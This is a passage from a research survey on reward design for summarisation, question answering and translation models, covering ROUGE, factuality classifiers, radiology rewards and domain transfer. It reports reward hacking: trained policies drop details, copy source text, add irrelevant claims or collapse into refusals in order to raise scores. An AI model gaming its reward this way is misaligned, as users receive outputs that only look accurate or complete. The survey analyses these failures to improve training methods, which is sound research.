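| Follows from the article (classifier) | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% | – |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 | – |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 | – |
| Words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% | – |

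With the weaker penalty, the share of fully supported summaries doubled and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points. The raters also preferred these summaries for content and concision, so the lower ROUGE doesn't indicate lower quality. They judged fewer than a quarter of the references to be supported, and a policy that stops imitating the references' unsupported additions will match them less.

The classifier's pass rate rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, which suggests that most of the gain was real. But the classifier was much more lenient than the raters before and after training. By majority vote, the raters found unsupported content in 39 of the 100 summaries from the best run. In 28 of these, the problem was a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title, and the classifier had accepted most of the 28. More training on this reward is unlikely to remove errors that the classifier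 doesn't detect.

The policy did not copy whole sentences. A measure close to the average length of a copied passage rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words. But the policy did learn to give less detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the run with the stronger penalty in which the classifier's label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. The summary had dropped a detail in 27 of them and replaced one with something more general in 13. For example, a summary about astronauts changed from "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". In another case, two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park became two people arrested after a boy's death, which is safer but omits the reason for the arrests.

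A model with 220 million parameters went much further, writing summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is less effective with a small starting model because such a model gives uninformative summaries too high a probability for the penalty to prevent them.

They also tested whether reinforcement learning was necessary by using the same classifier to discard XSum references that did not follow from their articles, then running ordinary next-token training on the remaining 60% of the training set. The raters found 31.3% of the resulting summaries fully supported, only slightly more than without the filter.

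### Tables and radiology reports

Matching words against the source is a crude but workable check on generators that describe tables. In 2020, Rebuffel and colleagues used PARENT as a reward for such generators. PARENT gives credit for words from the table as well as words from the reference, so when the reference omits a birth year, a generator is penalized less for stating the correct year than for inventing one. But word matching doesn't check which fact a number belongs to. If a table lists a singer's birth in 1948 and her first album in 1971, "born in 1971" matches the table just as well as "born in 1948".

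Radiology offers a stricter check, because chest X-ray reports mostly concern a short list of conditions. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, trained a summariser to turn a radiologist's detailed findings into a short conclusion. A rule-based program, the CheXpert labeller, reads a conclusion and records whether each condition is present. If $v_i$ is the status of condition $i$ in the reference and $\hat v_i$ its status in the output, the reward is

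$$r = \lambda_1\, \text{ROUGE-L} + \lambda_2\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[v_i = \hat v_i]$$

In one example, the radiologist wrote that pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) "is seen". A summary that says "no pneumothorax is observed" has a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while a correct paraphrase has 0.44. The second term of the reward is higher for the paraphrase.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on about 90,000 reports from Stanford's hospital and 84,000 from Rhode Island Hospital, using each reward alone and both together. They kept the next-token loss in every version. Factual F1 measures how well the summaries identify each condition across the whole test set, averaged over conditions.

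| Training | Stanford, ROUGE-L | Stanford, factual F1 | Rhode Island, ROUGE-L | Rhode Island, factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Correctness reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

Training on the ROUGE reward alone raised factual F1 by 7.3 points at Stanford and 4.0 at Rhode Island, compared with 10 and 6.1 for the correctness reward. Zhang and colleagues call this their most surprising result, and it is direct evidence that training on overlap can make text more accurate. The correctness reward's remaining lead of two to three points may be partly an artefact, because the labeller that computes factual F1 also supplied that reward but played no part in training the ROUGE model.

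ROUGE probably succeeded because radiologists describe conditions in standard phrases, so matching the reference's wording usually means naming the right condition. The starting model also overused a stock phrase, which rewarding overlap could correct. It wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its Stanford summaries, regardless of the findings, while radiologists wrote it in 17%. Training with both rewards lowered the model's rate to 24%.

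Two radiologists compared summaries from the combined run with those of the starting model on 50 Stanford reports. They judged the combined run's summary more correct in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%. They rated it better overall in 48% and worse in 28%, but less fluent in 33% and more fluent in 7%. They did not see summaries from the ROUGE-only run, so it is unclear whether the correctness reward made a difference that radiologists would notice.

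The correctness reward also has gaps that a policy could exploit. It ignores severity and whether a problem is on the left or the right. It also weights every condition equally, present or absent, so if a patient has one of eight conditions, a summary that misses it still gets 7/8. Zhang and colleagues used plain accuracy as the reward, even though they chose F1 for evaluation because accuracy has this weakness.

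Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, dispensed with the list of conditions. They trained models to write a report directly from the X-ray image, and rewarded each section of the report for resembling the same section of the reference in meaning. A frozen neural network turns every sentence into a vector. With $d_{ij}$ as the distance between output sentence $i$ and reference sentence $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward for a section with $n$ output sentences and $m$ reference sentences is

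$$r = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j d_{ij} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i d_{ij}\right)$$

The first sum penalises output sentences unlike anything in the reference, and the second penalises reference sentences that the output doesn't cover. Sentence order has no effect, which suits a list of separate findings. A stricter version, based on the Hausdorff distance, uses only the worst-matched sentence instead of the averages.

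They compared both versions with supervised training alone, a reward for correct formatting and a reward for matching the reference exactly. The table gives averages over three models on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of X-rays and reports. RadGraph F1 compares the clinical terms in two reports and the relations between them, while CheXbert F1 compares the conditions they report. The Hausdorff averages for the conclusions are calculated from the three models' results.

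| Training | Findings, RadGraph | Findings, CheXbert | Conclusion, RadGraph | Conclusion, CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.202 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.606 |
| Format reward | 0.203 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.617 |
| Exact-match reward | 0.172 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.566 |
| Average distance | 0.218 | 0.498 | 0.246 | 0.600 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.219 | 0.515 | 0.171 | 0.641 |

On the findings, the Hausdorff reward was best on both clinical scores, though by small margins. On the conclusions, the two scores give almost opposite rankings. Exact matching has the highest RadGraph and the lowest CheXbert, while Hausdorff has the lowest RadGraph and the highest CheXbert. Exact matching showed the same pattern on the conclusions of a second collection. This may be because a policy can match a conclusion exactly only when the radiologist used a stock phrase such as "No acute disease", so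 the reward would favour stock phrases and lead the policy to miss conditions. Gulluk and colleagues did not test this explanation.

None of these comparisons includes a model trained on ROUGE, so they don't show whether sentence vectors are a better reward than word overlap. Vectors may also share one of ROUGE's weaknesses, since sentences that differ only in the word "no" can have similar vectors.

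### Shorter answers and copied sentences

Many factuality rewards measure the share of an output's sentences or claims that some evidence supports. This changes when a guess pays. Suppose $S$ of $n$ sentences have support, and a policy considers adding another that has support with probability $q$. The expected share rises when

$$\frac{S+q}{n+1} > \frac{S}{n} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{S}{n}$$

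The threshold is the full current score, compared with half of it under ROUGE-1, so wild guesses rarely raise the reward. But this threshold also penalises good sentences. If four sentences have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the expected reward is about 0.92. Deleting all but the first raises it to 0.99, so the highest-scoring answer is the single safest sentence.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, observed much the same in training. Their models answered questions from retrieved passages. A classifier judged whether the passages supported each sentence of an answer, and the reward was the share of supported sentences. They trained the chat model Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO alone, with GRPO plus a KL penalty, and with GRPO plus a penalty for copying. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. An empty sentence is one that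 the classifier counts as supported when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match checks whether the answer contains the expected short answers.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
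| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and lost much of their useful content. Copying nearly doubled, for a reason that Pham and colleagues express in a formula. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences with support, the average reward is

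$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copied sentences are almost always supported, so $s_c$ exceeds $s_a$ and copying more raises the reward, even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable. Before training, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself lacked support 3.7 times as often as those it copied. Human labels on another collection also found errors in 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the gap is not simply classifier bias. Copying is a good strategy if the user wants quotations, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge, but the fall in exact match is harder to justify.

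The penalties mostly replaced one problem with another. The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The starting model already refused some questions, so the policy could refuse more often without moving far from it. With the copy penalty, the model refused almost two thirds of the questions and still had an average reward of 92, so the classifier must have counted most refusals as supported.

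### Irrelevant and missing answers

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the same chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five published methods for improving factuality. Three of the methods use reinforcement learning, each with a different hand-designed reward.

FactGRPO, a method for long answers, uses a reward that avoids the pressure towards a single sentence. Its main term is $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. An answer with one claim can get at most 1/2, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, gets 9/10. But any supported claim counts, whether or not it answers the question. If a biography has 6 supported claims out of 10, adding a supported but irrelevant one raises this term from 0.55 (6/11) to 0.58 (7/12). The full formula also has a term for relevance,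 scored by a language model, but in practice it had much less influence. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims, and that 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained at least one.

Their comparison gives little sign that training caused this, although they describe it as reward hacking. Among the methods that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained such claims, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. The formula does create the incentive, but the policy may not have trained long enough to exploit it, because this run used only a tenth of the published number of training steps.

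KnowRL trains on short questions, and its reward includes a term that gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. On this term alone, answering beats declining only when $2q - (1-q) > 1$, so the chance $q$ of being right must exceed two thirds. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the untrained model was right in 18% of the answers it attempted, so declining would nearly always have the higher expected reward. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method in its original setting, every run that used the released learning rate or skipped the preliminary supervised stage collapsed into refusals. Runs with other settings did not.

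FAITH, the third method, accepts any output that appears within a short correct answer, and its supervised stage uses similarly short targets. The model learned to reply in a word or two, even when asked for a biography. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, its accuracy fell from 41.6% to 17.0%. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, down from 12 before training, yet their precision was the highest of any method.

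Apart from that artefact, the only significant improvement over the untrained model on the common tests was FactGRPO's small gain in F1 on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342, when irrelevant claims did not count. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, in smaller runs than the original ones, so the methods may work better at full scale. The evaluation used VeriScore, which also ignores relevance. Removing irrelevant claims lowered VeriScore precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers.

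### A readability formula

The same kind of failure occurs with rewards that have nothing to do with facts. Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, wanted a model to rewrite scientific abstracts for the general public. An obvious reward is the Automated Readability Index, which estimates the years of schooling that a reader needs:

$$\text{ARI} = 4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43$$

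They found that training on this index was highly unstable and often produced texts that looked simpler but still contained many technical terms. The formula helps explain this, because splitting 24-word sentences into 12-word ones lowers the index by six school grades without changing the vocabulary. Getting the same reduction from shorter words would require cutting the average word length by about 1.3 letters, and short words can still be obscure.

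Their solution was to reward short sentences and common words separately, with more weight on the words. They measured how common a word is by its frequency in Wikipedia. The best model lowered the reading level by about six grades, compared with about three for supervised training. Too much weight on sentence length again made training unstable and the texts worse. Neither reward measures whether the simplified text is still true, so accuracy depends on the starting model and the KL penalty. Wang, Sterman and colleagues report that accuracy did not decline.

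### Stronger penalties and combined scores

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest remedy, but Roit and colleagues' two runs suggest that it also reduces the gain in factuality. The run with the stronger penalty recovered 3.0 of the 3.5 ROUGE-1 points lost under the weaker one, and most of the lost length. However, it increased the share of fully supported summaries by only 12 percentage points, instead of 29. Less random sampling in that run may explain part of this difference.

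Another approach combines several imperfect checks. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, generated two similar summaries of each document and scored them with two automatic measures. One compares the meaning of the summary's sentences with the source, and the other is SummaC, the sentence-by-sentence entailment measure. They kept only the pairs in which both measures scored the same summary higher, discarding about 30%. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring summary in each pair more probable relative to the other. This avoids choosing weights for the two scores, and they report that it was much more stable than their early attempts to use such scores directly as rewards.

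The table shows results on XSum. AlignScore is a separate automatic measure of whether the source supports a summary. The last column shows how often ChatGPT judged the new summaries better overall than the starting model's, on 500 articles.

| Model | AlignScore | ROUGE-L | Preferred by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
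| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 → 88.7 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |

AlignScore rose for every model, though the newer ones had little room to improve. ROUGE-L fell for all four models, both here and on a collection of Reddit posts. ChatGPT preferred the starting model's summaries in seven of the eight comparisons. When Ye and colleagues asked for its reasons, they found that it preferred more detailed summaries, while the trained models had left details out to avoid errors. Combining two measures can't correct this tendency if both measure only whether the source supports the summary. No human raters checked whether the new summaries were more accurate.

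Requiring the two measures to agree raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other five, compared with using both measures without this filter. The largest gain was for BART on XSum, from 78.5 to 86.6.

### Credit for single sentences

Pham and colleagues changed both what earns a reward and which text receives it. Ordinary GRPO gives a copied sentence the same advantage as the good sentences around it. In samples from their starting models, GRPO would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, and 76% of the supported, non-empty sentences that the models wrote themselves.

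Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if at least half of its words belong to passages of five or more words copied from the source, or if it is empty in the sense above. Otherwise, its credit depends on the classifier's probability $p$ that the passages support it. At the threshold they used, the formula reduces to

$$\text{credit} = \max(0,\; 1 + \log_2 p)$$

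The credit is 0 for $p$ up to 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75 and 1 at 1. The method then standardises the credits over all the sentences in the group of answers, as GRPO does with the rewards for whole outputs. Copied, empty and unsupported sentences get the lowest possible credit, so the update makes them less probable whenever any sentence in the group has a higher credit. In one example, an answer consists of a copied sentence, an empty one and a good one. GRPO gave all three an advantage of 0.5, while the new method gave the good sentence 1 and each of the others −1.

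They tested four models on five question sets. At the median, the share of self-written sentences without support fell by 38%, and the number with support rose by 46%. Answers did not become substantially shorter in any of the 20 combinations of model and question set. A sentence-level reward alone, without the tests for copied and empty sentences, led to more copying than before training in every combination.

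Human annotators confirmed part of this. For one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, they found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. They did not clearly prefer the trained model's answers, choosing them in 22 of 75 comparisons and the original model's in 12, with the rest tied. That difference is small enough to be chance. Two language models that judged whole answers rated the trained and original models about equal.

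It also has a drawback for questions that the passages don't answer. Refusals earn no credit, so on Qwen3.5-9B they fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. When the passages contained no answer, one of the judges preferred the original model's refusal. The copying test detects only identical wording, so a policy could learn to paraphrase the source very closely. However, Pham and colleagues found fewer near-copies after training in 17 of the 20 combinations.

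### Overlap as a check on coverage

A reference is still useful for detecting what an answer leaves out, and adding overlap to the reward reduces factuality only modestly when the references are good. In Zhang and colleagues' study, adding ROUGE-L to the correctness reward raised ROUGE-L by 1.3 points at Stanford and 1.8 at Rhode Island, and lowered factual F1 by 1.4 and 0.6. Factuality would probably fall more on XSum, because an overlap term would pull the policy back towards references that Roit and colleagues' raters mostly found unsupported.

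Overlap can also be checked during training without being part of the reward, so the policy has no incentive to guess the reference's wording. Pham and colleagues kept coverage out of the reward but used it only to evaluate finished models. The original models' answers covered 45.0% of the reference answer on average. Coverage fell to 42.0% with the support reward and KL penalty and to 31.4% with the copy penalty, and rose to 46.8% with credit for single sentences. Training raised the support reward in all three cases, so that reward did not reveal the two declines in coverage.

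## Evidence on transfer to other domains

Researchers developed most of these rewards on news articles, image captions or X-ray reports, but people also need summaries of contracts, patient letters and court judgments. Transfer to such texts involves three separate questions: whether a trained policy keeps its improvement on them, whether the score still separates good outputs from bad ones, and whether anyone can compute the reward at all. The last question arises because ROUGE requires references and a clinical rule requires a list of conditions. The answers can differ, since a policy could keep its gain in a domain that has no references, and a reward could be easy to compute in a domain where it measures nothing useful.

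### Policies tested without further training

Three papers tested summarisers trained on CNN/Daily Mail, unchanged, on other news collections. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) compared a control that had only next-token training with a version that added a ROUGE-L reward and another that alternated between two new rewards from one batch to the next. The first new reward was a form of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words, which were identified by a model that had learned from Wikipedia which phrases answer people's questions. The second was the average probability, according to an entailment classifier, that each output sentence follows from the reference.

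In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) built a system that selects sentences from the article and rewrites each one. Their ROUGE reward trained only the selection step and left the rewriting network fixed, so the policy could not learn to produce fragments like those in the summaries of Paulus and colleagues. They compared the system with the pointer-generator, a supervised model that can copy words. Both papers used DUC-2002, a contest dataset, as the new domain. In *Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, Keneshloo, Ramakrishnan and Reddy (2018) tested the same two designs on Newsroom. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores multiplied by 100.

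| Paper | Training on CNN/Daily Mail | CNN/Daily Mail | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasunuru and Bansal | Next-token loss | 39.41 | 35.50 (DUC-2002) |
| | ROUGE-L reward added | 39.99 | 35.97 |
| | Weighted ROUGE and entailment rewards added | 40.43 | 38.95 |
| Chen and Bansal | Pointer-generator, next-token loss | 39.53 | 37.22 (DUC-2002) |
| | Select and rewrite, ROUGE reward | 40.04 | 39.46 |
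| Keneshloo and colleagues | Pointer-generator, next-token loss | 39.77 | 26.59 (Newsroom) |
| | Select and rewrite, ROUGE reward | 41.18 | 21.93 |

The plain ROUGE-L reward added 0.58 points on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.47 on DUC-2002, so most of the small gain transferred. But the supervised models in the first two papers have nearly the same design, and their scores differ by 0.12 points on CNN/Daily Mail and 1.72 on DUC-2002. Differences in implementation or scoring evidently affect DUC-2002 scores more than the ROUGE-L reward does.

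The other results show larger changes, in opposite directions. The gain from the weighted ROUGE and entailment rewards grew from 1.02 points to 3.45 on DUC-2002, and the lead of the select-and-rewrite system grew from 0.51 to 2.24. The same design went from 1.41 points ahead of the pointer-generator to 4.66 behind on Newsroom. It is unclear how much of this is due to the reward, because the two systems also differ in design. Chen and Bansal found that the reward alone raised their system's ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04 on CNN/Daily Mail, but their DUC-2002 test did not include a version without the reward.

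Summary length could explain the pattern. The averages listed by Keneshloo and colleagues imply that references are about 55 words long on CNN/Daily Mail and 30 on Newsroom, if their word counts are per sentence. Summaries for the DUC-2002 contest were supposed to be about 100 words long. Lengthening a summary from 55 to 75 words raises the highest possible ROUGE-1 from 0.71 to 0.86 against a 100-word reference, but lowers it from 0.71 to 0.57 against a 30-word one. A policy that had learned to write longer summaries than the supervised model would therefore tend to score higher than that model on DUC-2002 and lower on Newsroom, even if its summaries were no better or worse.

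Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward encourages longer output. They multiply it by the ratio of output length to reference length to stop very short sentences from scoring well. Used alone on CNN/Daily Mail, the reward raised METEOR, which favours recall, by 1.88 points but ROUGE-1 by only 0.12, a pattern that longer summaries could produce. Pasunuru and Bansal attribute the DUC-2002 gain to transferable skills in choosing important content and staying consistent. They may be partly right, but showing this would require comparing summaries of equal length.

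All the DUC-2002 and Newsroom figures are overlap scores. Both pairs of researchers who used DUC-2002 also collected human ratings, but only for CNN/Daily Mail summaries. The transfer experiments therefore did not directly measure whether the summaries of unfamiliar articles were accurate.

### Further training in the new domain

Keneshloo and colleagues responded to the poor Newsroom result with a method called TransferRL, which trains on both domains. It begins with next-token training on a source collection. At each later step it takes one batch of articles from the source and one from the target collection, and applies self-critical training to both with the combined loss

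$$L = (1 - \zeta)\, L_{\text{source}} + \zeta\, L_{\text{target}}$$

The weight $\zeta$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, which moves the policy from one domain to the other. A next-token loss stays in the mixture throughout training. The table shows ROUGE-1 with Newsroom as the source and CNN/Daily Mail as the target. None of the models was trained on articles from DUC-2003 or DUC-2004.

| Training | Newsroom | CNN/Daily Mail | DUC-2003 | DUC-2004 |
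|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, Newsroom only | 36.16 | 33.58 | 28.03 | 29.85 |
| Next-token, both collections pooled | 30.26 | 38.23 | 26.71 | 27.96 |
| Next-token, Newsroom then CNN/Daily Mail | 35.37 | 34.51 | 28.19 | 29.83 |
| TransferRL | 36.50 | 35.24 | 28.46 | 30.45 |

TransferRL beat ordinary fine-tuning (third row) on all four collections. On Newsroom, fine-tuning lost 0.79 points, while TransferRL gained 0.34. However, only TransferRL continued to train on Newsroom articles during the second stage, so the mixed batches, rather than the reward, may explain the difference. Next-token training on the same mixed batches would have been the natural control.

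On the two unseen collections, TransferRL gained 0.43 and 0.60 points over training on Newsroom alone. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of ±0.25 for every score, which looks too narrow for test sets of 624 and 500 articles. If the standard deviation of scores across articles is 10 points, the interval for 500 articles is about ±0.9. Comparing two models on the same articles gives a narrower interval, but gains of this size could still be due to chance.

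A small amount of target data did not help much. Keneshloo and colleagues also tried using 100 articles from DUC-2004 as the target data. TransferRL scored 29.54 on the rest of that collection, compared with 27.68 for ordinary fine-tuning, but the version trained without any DUC articles had scored 30.45 on the full collection. With 124 articles from DUC-2003 as the target data, the two methods were nearly equal, at 28.76 and 28.90.

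The German-English experiments by Kiegeland and Kreutzer, which they call "cross-domain", also concern adaptation, because the reinforcement learning used sentences from the new domain, talks, and BLEU rewards based on that domain's references. Minimum risk training helped the model trained on another domain far more than the one already trained on talks. It raised the former's score by 6.7 BLEU, about three quarters of the 9.03 points that supervised training on the same references added.

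When the model learned from its own translations of the talks without any reward, its BLEU did not change, so exposure to new sentences was not enough to improve it. The randomness of sampling affected BLEU more in the unfamiliar domain. Sampling closer to the model's most probable words raised BLEU there from 22.62 to 23.82, and sampling more randomly lowered it to 21.58. For the model already trained on the talks, these settings changed BLEU by less than 0.1. All the tests used talks, so they don't show whether the adapted model still translated its original kind of text as well as before.

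Adapting to a new domain by reinforcement learning can also be slow. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017) describes an entry to a translation contest in which systems had to adapt to a new domain using only a score for each translation they produced. Selecting suitable training sentences from a large general collection improved BLEU by about 1.5 points without reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning initially lowered BLEU by about 3 points, because the system had to try worse translations, and recovering that loss on development data took about 40,000 scored sentences. A domain with a few hundred references could not supply that much feedback without reusing each one many times.

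### From Reddit posts to news with a learned reward

The clearest evidence that a policy can keep its gain in a new domain comes from a study that used a learned reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained policies to increase the reward model's score. On Reddit posts, labellers gave the larger policy's summaries the top overall rating 45% of the time, compared with 20% for supervised training and 23% for the human references.

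They then ran these models on CNN/Daily Mail articles without further training, and labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summary | Average rating | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, given examples in the prompt | 4.60 | 142 |
| Supervised training on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| Learned reward on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| Supervised training on news | 5.40 | 300 |
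| Human reference | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5, supervised training on news | 5.92 | 316 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The first four rows show models with 6.7 billion parameters. Supervised training on Reddit made the news summaries slightly worse than those of the pretrained model. The policy trained with the learned reward scored 0.84 points higher than the supervised one, close to a model trained on news.

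Some of that difference comes from length. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that each extra 100 characters raises the rating by 0.38 for the supervised model and 0.87 for the policy trained with the reward. The 48 extra characters would then account for between 0.18 and 0.42 points, or roughly a fifth to a half of the difference. The ratings are also for overall quality, which correlated closely with coverage of the article, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in accuracy.

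The same transfer looks weaker when measured by ROUGE. The learned-reward policies still scored higher on news than the supervised Reddit models, as they did with the labellers, but the models trained on news scored far higher than both. The labellers' ratings of the best Reddit policy and the model of the same size trained on news differed by only 0.15 points. A model trained on another domain has had no chance to learn the length and style of news references. The Newsroom and DUC-2002 results rest on overlap scores alone, so they may exaggerate or hide changes in quality for the same reason.

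### Whether the score still measures quality

A metric can become worse at predicting human preferences even when the domain stays the same. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of Reddit summaries from supervised models, ROUGE matched the labellers' preferences about 57% of the time. For pairs from the policy trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The posts were of the same kind, but the summaries were better, and ROUGE could not detect the remaining differences. A validation study on one generation of models may therefore be out of date for the next, and moving to a new domain adds to this problem.

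Chang and colleagues measured differences between domains on a larger scale, using 18,219 comparisons from Chatbot Arena that a language model had sorted into six groups. About 44% concerned question answering, 23% writing, 17% mathematics and reasoning, and 12% code, with the rest divided between planning and multilingual prompts. As in their smaller test, they checked how often users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score, this time measured against a reference written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

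BLEU came closest to the learned reward models in writing and code, and did poorly in mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suggest that mathematically equivalent expressions are to blame, because they can look quite different. Suppose the reference is "x = 1/2" and the tokeniser splits it into five tokens: x, =, 1, / and 2. The wrong answer "x = 1/3" matches four of its five single tokens, three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two runs of four. Its BLEU is therefore

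$$\left(\tfrac{4}{5} \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.67$$

The correct answer "x = 0.5" shares no three-token sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is zero without smoothing. The problem can be worse in long solutions, because two valid proofs may share little beyond their first line, and a failed attempt may follow the reference closely up to the step where it goes wrong.

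The result for code is harder to explain, because two programs can also do the same job with different text. Users may have judged code mostly by its appearance and explanation, without running it, or one of the two answers may often have contained no usable code. The groups are also rough. More than a fifth of the "mathematics and reasoning" comparisons were classification tasks, and only 278 comparisons were multilingual. Chang and colleagues also suspect that their tokeniser poorly handles equations and languages that don't put spaces between words.

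Chang and colleagues used the domain results to choose a pool of training prompts that mostly involved writing. On the creative tasks in one test set, BLEU training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 51.3 to 66.7, close to the 67.2 reached with the learned reward, even though BLEU relied on a single reference and a request for a story has countless good answers. With the smaller Qwen model, the learned reward had a clearer lead, at 61.5 compared with 58.4. These gains don't show that BLEU can tell a good story from a dull one, because the base models still had much to learn about following requests. They list mathematical reasoning and multilingual tasks as the domains where BLEU is most likely to fail.

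Factuality measures can also fail on new kinds of text, as FEQA did when Koh and colleagues tried it on long documents. Entailment classifiers similarly have trouble with long sources. Pasunuru and Bansal found that scoring summaries against the full article worked less well than scoring them against the reference. They think this is probably because their classifiers had never been trained on such long texts. A classifier like this will still return a probability for a 40-page judgment, and users cannot tell from that probability that the input was unsuitable.

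### What a reward needs in a new domain

The requirements differ by type of reward.

| Reward | What it needs in the new domain |
|---|---|
| ROUGE or BLEU | Good references and a tokeniser that suits the language |
| Clinical-style rule | References, a list of the facts that matter, and a program that extracts them |
| Entailment from the source | A classifier that works on texts of that kind and length |
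| Learned reward model | Nothing to produce a score, but human judgements to check it |

The quality of the references also matters. On CNN/Daily Mail, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary. The researchers examined 143 of these comparisons, and in 20 the reference had lost by three points or more. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article. News sites had written the references as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. An organisation that uses existing abstracts, press releases or case notes as references could easily have the same problem.

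A rule that checks specific facts takes more work to transfer to another domain. Suppose a team trains a summariser of court judgments with Zhang and colleagues' radiology reward, which adds ROUGE-L to the share of medical conditions whose status matches the reference. The reference for one case reads "the court allowed the tenant's appeal on costs and dismissed it on possession". The policy's summary swaps "costs" and "possession", so the tenant appears to have won on the wrong issue.

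The code will run if the team changes nothing. The labeller checks for conditions such as pneumothorax, finds none in either text, and records a perfect match, as it does for every other summary of a case without medical facts. The training log therefore shows a factual score of 100%. This constant cancels out when self-critical training or GRPO subtracts a baseline, so the policy in effect trains on ROUGE-L alone. The swapped summary scores 0.85 on ROUGE-L because it has the same 13 words as the reference, 11 of them in the right order.

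The team therefore needs legal labels that link each claim to its outcome. The reference then contains the pairs (costs, allowed) and (possession, dismissed), and the swapped summary matches neither. If the labels were a plain list, with entries such as "appeal allowed" and "appeal dismissed", the swapped summary would still get a full score, because both entries are true of both texts. A plain list can work for a chest X-ray report because each condition concerns the same patient, but a judgment can decide several claims differently.

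The next step is to write a program that extracts these pairs. It must recognise that "affirmed", "upheld" and "the judgment below stands" can mean the same thing. It must also separate what the court decided from what a party argued or a dissenting judge would have preferred, which is rarely a problem in radiology reports. Lawyers would need to check the program's output on both reference and generated summaries, and repeat the check during training, because the policy will learn to write text that the program misreads in ways that raise the reward.

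Finally, the team must set the weights again. Most cases raise only a few of the possible issues, so a summary that mentions none would still score well, as with the radiology reward. Counting only the issues that appear in the reference or the output would fix this. Schluter found that much higher ROUGE scores are possible on court judgments than on news, so the balance with ROUGE-L must change too. After these changes, only the general form of the reward still comes from radiology.

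This means hand-designed factual rules take a lot of work to adapt to a new domain. Their gaps are easy to find, though, because anyone can read the list of conditions and see that it contains no legal terms.

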